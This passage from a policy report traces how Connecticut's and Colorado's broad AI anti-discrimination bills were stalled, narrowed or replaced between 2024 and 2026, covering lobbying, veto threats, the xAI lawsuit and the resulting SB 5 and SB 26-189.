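Maroney tried again in 2025 with a new SB 2, which kept most of the earlier duties on developers and deployers. It added duties for "integrators", businesses that build a high-risk AI system into another product or service. Lamont's rival bill, SB 1249, would have created an investment fund for AI and quantum technology and a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules. It also stated that using AI was no defence to claims such as unfair or deceptive practices. The General Law Committee approved both bills.

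On May 14, the day of the Senate vote, Maroney first offered to replace the mandates with protection from punitive damages for companies that followed recognised standards for managing AI. The offer failed to win enough support, and by the evening he had removed the sections on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2025) confirms that the amendment also removed the duty of reasonable care. The remaining provisions mostly covered disclosure, training and a ban on deepfake pornography.

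The Senate passed this version 32–4, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favour. Some supporters thought it gave up too much. CT Mirror (2025) reported that Senator Gary Winfield, a member of the legislature's Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for the bill but told the Senate it had "a glaring hole in it".

Lamont sounded more open the next day, and News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* quoted Ritter as saying the House would "love to run the bill" if Maroney and the administration reached a deal. They did not reach one. Lamont threatened another veto and Ritter again declined to call the bill, according to CT Mirror's review of the session.

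Lamont seems to have objected to almost any broad AI rules for business that neighbouring states did not share. The duty of care and the impact assessments don't easily explain this second failure, because Maroney had already given them up. A shortage of time doesn't explain it either, since the session had three weeks left.

### What Lamont signed in 2026

In 2026 Maroney took a different approach with SB 5, which regulates particular uses of AI. The Senate passed it 32–4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131–17 on May 1. Lamont signed it in late May as Public Act 26-15. Its official title, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), no longer mentions AI.

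Like SB 2, SB 5 covers training and telling people when AI affects them. Employers must notify applicants and employees when they use automated tools in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. They also cannot use the tool as a defence against a discrimination claim, a rule similar to the clause in Lamont's own 2025 bill. The employment duties apply to systems that employers deploy on or after October 1, 2027, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight.

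SB 5 drops the duty of reasonable care, and its rules on automated decisions don't cover lending, housing or insurance. It will require an employer that installs a résumé-ranking program in 2028 to tell applicants about it, but won't require the employer to check beforehand whether the program discriminates.

Lawyers disagree about that last point. Marmor and colleagues read the employment rules as requiring disclosure but not risk assessments or internal governance, and note that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination". Faegre Drinker's alert *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) tells companies that they must carry out risk assessments. The first reading is more likely to be right about employment, because CBIA had complained about impact assessments for years, yet its long list of objections to SB 5's employment rules does not mention them.

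Much of SB 5 covers subjects that SB 2 did not. It restricts social media feeds for minors, requires chatbot operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, and protects whistleblowers at companies that build the most powerful models. It also creates a regulatory sandbox.

These additions help explain why Lamont accepted SB 5. The social media, chatbot and sandbox provisions came from two bills he had backed, SB 86 and HB 5037. Folding them into SB 5 meant a veto would have killed his own proposals, and CT Mirror (2026) took the merger as a sign that he was willing to let them pass or fail with Maroney's. Attorney General William Tong also supported Maroney's proposals from the first days of the session. The bill mostly avoided broad new duties on business, as CT Mirror (2026) noted after the Senate vote.

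Lamont's explanation was that social media companies were harming children and that the state could "no longer wait for Washington". In *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), he said the law balanced protection for children and workers with innovation. In 2024 he had wanted states to act together or not at all. But he had always been willing to act on specific harms such as deepfakes, so the change was smaller than it looks.

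SB 5 also had opponents. Some Republican senators said they had no time to read the final text, which Maroney introduced on the day of the vote. Parents and digital rights groups objected that checking social media users' ages would require companies to collect more personal data. CBIA opposed the employment sections, arguing in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that they could penalise employers for using common, lawful tools. Rutigliano, who had worried in 2024 about scaring companies away, supported SB 5 and told the House that it "isn't overbearing."

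### Lobbyists, the governor or the speaker?

Lamont's opposition is the best explanation for SB 2's defeat. In 2024 Ritter asked for an explicit veto threat, got one, and did not call the bill for a vote. In 2025 he asked for a deal with the administration, saw none, and again did not call the bill. In 2026 there was a deal, and the House voted. The bills also changed over those years, but the 2025 SB 2 had already lost its most disputed sections and still failed.

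Because Ritter controlled the calendar, Lamont never had to use his veto. Ritter may have had his own doubts about the bill. In May 2025 he said he tended to agree with the governor and that Connecticut was "too small" to go first, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*. In 2024, however, he described himself as "stuck between" Maroney and Lamont, which suggests he wasn't looking for a reason to kill the bill.

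The case for lobbying as the main cause is weaker. Lazzaro thought industry opposition seemed to have had an effect, and Lamont's arguments resembled the Consumer Technology Association's. But Lamont was a former cable television entrepreneur whose economic development department opposed the bill, and he could easily have reached the same view without the advertisements. In 2026 he signed SB 5 over CBIA's objections to its employment rules. Lobbying probably had more effect on the details. CBIA credits its advocacy with securing trade secret protection in those rules and having the attorney general enforce them instead of private lawsuits.

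## How did Colorado's bill become law, and why was it replaced before it took effect?

SB 205 passed 28 days after Rodriguez introduced it, although nearly every group that took a side wanted it changed or stopped. The objections continued after Polis signed it. Over the next two years Rodriguez tried twice to revise the law, and in 2026 he sponsored the bill that repealed it.

### Twenty-eight days

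Rodriguez introduced SB 205 on April 10, 2024, and the session ended on May 8. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 24, the same day the Connecticut Senate passed SB 2. Rodriguez brought an amendment that replaced the entire text. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the amendment included revisions made in Connecticut. The committee approved the bill 3–2 on party lines. Senator Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican who voted no, thought 13 days were too few to settle so many definitions.

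Business witnesses said the bill would stifle a young technology. Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a group whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, argued that one can't always tell who or what caused a biased result, and preferred to strengthen existing civil rights law. Tracing the cause is a real difficulty, but it matters less when a company only has to show reasonable care.

The Polis administration wanted to slow down. Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology told the committee that Colorado could get "too far ahead or sideways" of federal rules, and offered to support a task force that would write a bill with industry. Rodriguez answered that critics had also called Colorado's privacy act both too strong and too weak, and that legislators would have another year to fix any remaining problems before the AI law took effect.

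He replaced the text again on May 2, and the Senate passed the bill 23–11 the next day. A House committee approved it 7–4 on Saturday, May 4. The full House passed it 41–22 on May 8, with about six Democrats joining most Republicans against it. The Senate then accepted the House's changes and passed the final version 28–7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill.

The amendments mostly narrowed the bill. The May 2 text, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), still defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment. The signed act covers only use that "results in" such treatment, so legislators made this change in the last week. They also removed the state's district attorneys as enforcers. TCAI, a group that campaigns for transparency in AI, calculated in *Is this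 bill worth signing?* (2024) that this cut the number of potential enforcers from 23 to one, and blamed industry lobbying.

### Who registered for and against

Lobbyists in Colorado register a position on each bill for each client. Roughly 90 clients appear in the list for SB 205 on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking website. The list has far more rows than that because it repeats many entries and some clients hired several lobbyists. About 50 of the clients were registered as "amending" at some point, and most of the rest only monitored the bill.

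| Position | Clients |
|---|---|
| Supporting | Consumer Reports |
| Opposing up to the final vote | Consumer Technology Association, Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, South Metro Denver Chamber, Westminster Chamber of Commerce, U.S. Chamber of Commerce (from May 7) and a few others |
| Opposing at first | Verizon (amending from May 1), Colorado AFL-CIO (amending from May 4, monitoring from May 6), AFT Colorado (amending from May 6), Teamsters Local 455 (monitoring from May 8) |
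| Amending | Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, TechNet, Colorado Technology Association, Colorado Chamber of Commerce, ACLU of Colorado and many others |

The Sum & Substance reported that many technology companies moved from opposing the bill to seeking amendments. The lobbyist registrations show only Verizon doing so, and another Verizon lobbyist had been registered as amending since mid-April. Google, Microsoft and TechNet never registered as opposed. Some companies may well have softened their position in private, but the registrations do not show that the amendments won over many opponents.

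The AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, changed its registration on the bill from opposing to amending on May 4. Its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, still testified against the bill that day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). Forseth sat on the same panel as a witness from the Denver Metro Chamber, which also opposed the bill. Of the 17 witnesses that evening, 11 wanted amendments and one spoke in support.

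Labour and business objected to the bill for almost opposite reasons. Matthew Scherer told Connecticut Public, in *In writing the country’s most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness*, that unions and civil-society groups feared the bill lacked the "teeth" to make companies change. He was concerned that it gave individuals no specific right to sue.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, thought the bill demanded too much. In a letter to Polis, it called the process "rushed" and said the definition of AI could describe all software. It also warned that people would appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported after the signing. The bill did allow appeals without any sign of discrimination, but rejected applicants rarely have such a sign, so a right that required one would be of little use.

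Lobbying registrations are good evidence of what position a client declared and when. They do not show what changes a client wanted, how much it spent on the bill, or whether legislators listened. The ACLU of Colorado and Google, for example, were both registered as "amending." CCIA registered as opposed on May 24, a week after Polis signed the bill. An insurance association had one lobbyist registered as opposing and another as amending at the same time. Workday, which denied any involvement in Colorado, is not on the list.

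### Why Rodriguez went on alone

After Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's bill, only Colorado remained in the two-state plan. Rodriguez could drop his bill, accept the task force that the Polis administration wanted, or make Colorado the only state with such a law. Ruthie Barko of TechNet warned that the state could become an island of regulation.

Rodriguez relied heavily on the long delay before the law took effect, which gave the attorney general's office more than a year to take comments as it wrote detailed rules. That office feared that the bill had too few guardrails, the opposite of the governor's concern, and its representative took a neutral position before the House committee. The delay helped with both objections because it left time to strengthen the rules or relax the law.

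### Why Polis signed "with reservations"

Some at the Capitol speculated that Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, would veto the bill. The Consumer Technology Association and some companies urged him to veto it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). But earlier in May he had told reporters that he was comfortable with the bill because its late effective date left "ample time for any improvements".

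Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, and sent legislators a letter explaining his "reservations". He wrote that the law created "a complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, and that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He hoped the law would further a national discussion but preferred federal rules, and he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the act before 2026.

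Some of the changes Polis wanted went beyond fine-tuning. According to Connecticut Public, he asked for rules that focused on software developers rather than on small companies using their products. He also objected that the law could be used against companies whose AI discriminated unintentionally. But most worries about biased software concern unintended results, so meeting that objection would have given up much of the law's purpose.

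### Two failed revisions in 2025

A state task force was due to start work in September 2024 and report in February 2025. It brought together developers, deployers, business leaders, consumer groups and labour advocates. Trade groups kept pressing for changes, and BSA, a software industry association, prepared a marked-up copy of the act in December.

Rodriguez introduced a narrower replacement, SB 318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. It would have given small businesses more exemptions, limited the right to appeal, clarified trade secret protections, and ended the duty to proactively report risks of discrimination. It would also have delayed the law until 2027, and until 2029 for certain small businesses, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *What’s Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025).

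Much of the technology sector still wanted more changes. Barko said "substantial factor" remained too vague, and TechNet's members hoped to limit the law to decisions that no human reviewed. That limit was close to the "controlling factor" test that Connecticut had abandoned a year earlier. Barko also objected to a cure period of only seven days and to the lack of an exemption for fraud detection. Colorado Politics (2025) reported that schools and universities also had concerns about the deadline.

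Labour groups thought they had conceded enough, and Forseth told a Senate committee on May 5 that they had given business 90% of what it wanted. Rodriguez hinted that day that he would keep only a short delay in the bill, but then asked the committee to kill it, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. Democrats rejected a Republican amendment to postpone the law until January 2027. A last-minute push by Polis and other leading officials for the same delay also failed.

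In August, Polis called a special session to deal with an $800 million budget deficit, and AI took up much of the session. Rodriguez proposed replacing the 2024 rules with disclosure requirements. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, negotiating for hospitals, small businesses and technology companies, withdrew over a liability clause, arguing that it would make developers jointly responsible for discrimination by deployers.

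With no deal left, Rodriguez removed almost everything from his bill except a new start date of June 30, 2026. Colorado Politics' *Tech group lauds move to delay new AI regulation* (2025) quotes the Colorado Technology Association welcoming the extra time. The delay became law, which put the start date a few weeks after the end of the next regular session.

### A private negotiation and a lawsuit

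Polis appointed a new task force of 18 people in October 2025. *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the Colorado Chamber had recommended the task force and proposed a similar format, and that the meetings were not fully public. The members included Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, and Adam Fox of a consumer health group. In March 2026 the task force announced unanimous agreement on a draft bill.

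Federal pressure grew over the same months. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that targeted SB 205 as "excessive State regulation" and directed federal agencies to challenge such laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn SB 205, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A central claim was that the law violated developers' free speech rights by making them build a preference for diversity into their products.

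Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and the federal court approved the joint request on April 27. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026), the order bars Weiser from even opening an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI will not file that motion until 28 days after Weiser finishes writing rules. The judge did not decide whether SB 205 was constitutional.

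xAI's lawsuit explains the halt to enforcement much better than it explains the new law. The task force had published its draft in March, before xAI sued, and the bill that followed was nearly identical to that draft.

### What SB 26-189 removed and kept

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) lists co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so SB 205 never came into operation.

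| | SB 205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | "Automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk-management policy and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Documents from developers to deployers | Yes | Yes |
| Notice | A notice before the decision, with details of the system | A simple notice beforehand, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
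| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

The new law requires far less than SB 205, but in some ways it covers more. A system "materially influences" a decision if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). The technology doesn't have to be AI as SB 205 defined it, since a program that only checks whether an answer falls within a set range could qualify, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026). The law also has no exemption based on company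 size, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). But it broadly exempts health-care providers covered by federal privacy law, except when they use such tools in employment.

Under SB 26-189, the employer in the earlier example, which ranks 500 applicants and reads only the top 50, must post a notice about the tool and send each of the 450 people it never considered a plain explanation of the tool's role. They can ask to correct their data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though a large employer might argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable. The law doesn't require the employer to check whether the ranking puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

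If the ranking discriminates, applicants can still sue under existing law. SB 26-189 divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their responsibility, and voids any contract clause that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination. The Chamber had objected in August 2025 to making either company liable for the other's share, and SB 26-189 does not do so.

### The lobbying behind the replacement

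Rodriguez told a Senate committee on May 5 that SB 205 had failed because of the "massive amounts of money" technology companies spent. He said legislators could have built a new wing at the Capitol with that money. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) includes no figure from him. He also blamed the Trump administration's change of direction on AI regulation, and complained that his own new bill had "no testing, no requirements".

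Industry pressure contributed to the law's replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) names the Chamber of Progress among the groups that urged Colorado to drop what the article calls audit mandates, although SB 205 had let companies assess themselves. Brianna Titone, the House sponsor of the 2025 rewrite, said venture capitalists were still unhappy with it after months of negotiation.

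Governor Polis already wanted SB 205 changed, so lobbyists did not have to persuade him. He had asked for changes on the day he signed it, and he later chose the members of the task force that wrote its replacement. Industry probably had its greatest influence in that task force, where the Colorado Chamber helped shape both the process and the text.

Consumer and labour groups also accepted the deal, though without much enthusiasm. Fox said all sides had made concessions. Dennis Dougherty, director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, belonged to a coalition that called itself "cautiously optimistic". Rodriguez won one change to the task force's draft, which had allowed companies up to 90 days to fix violations. He called that a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The final law allows 60 days and ends the right to fix violations in 2030. At the signing, he told CBS News that in 2024 he had been "maybe a little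 bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

### The fight over the rules

The lobbying then moved to the attorney general's office, which must adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. Weiser published a draft on August 11, 2026, and a revised one on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and any duty to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

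Enforcement may start later than January, because the April court order also covers any law that replaced SB 205 in the 2026 session. If the order stands and xAI continues its case, Weiser could not enforce the law until at least six weeks after he finishes the rules. But xAI may not continue, since the new law leaves out the language on diversity that it had attacked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that there was "really nothing to litigate now".
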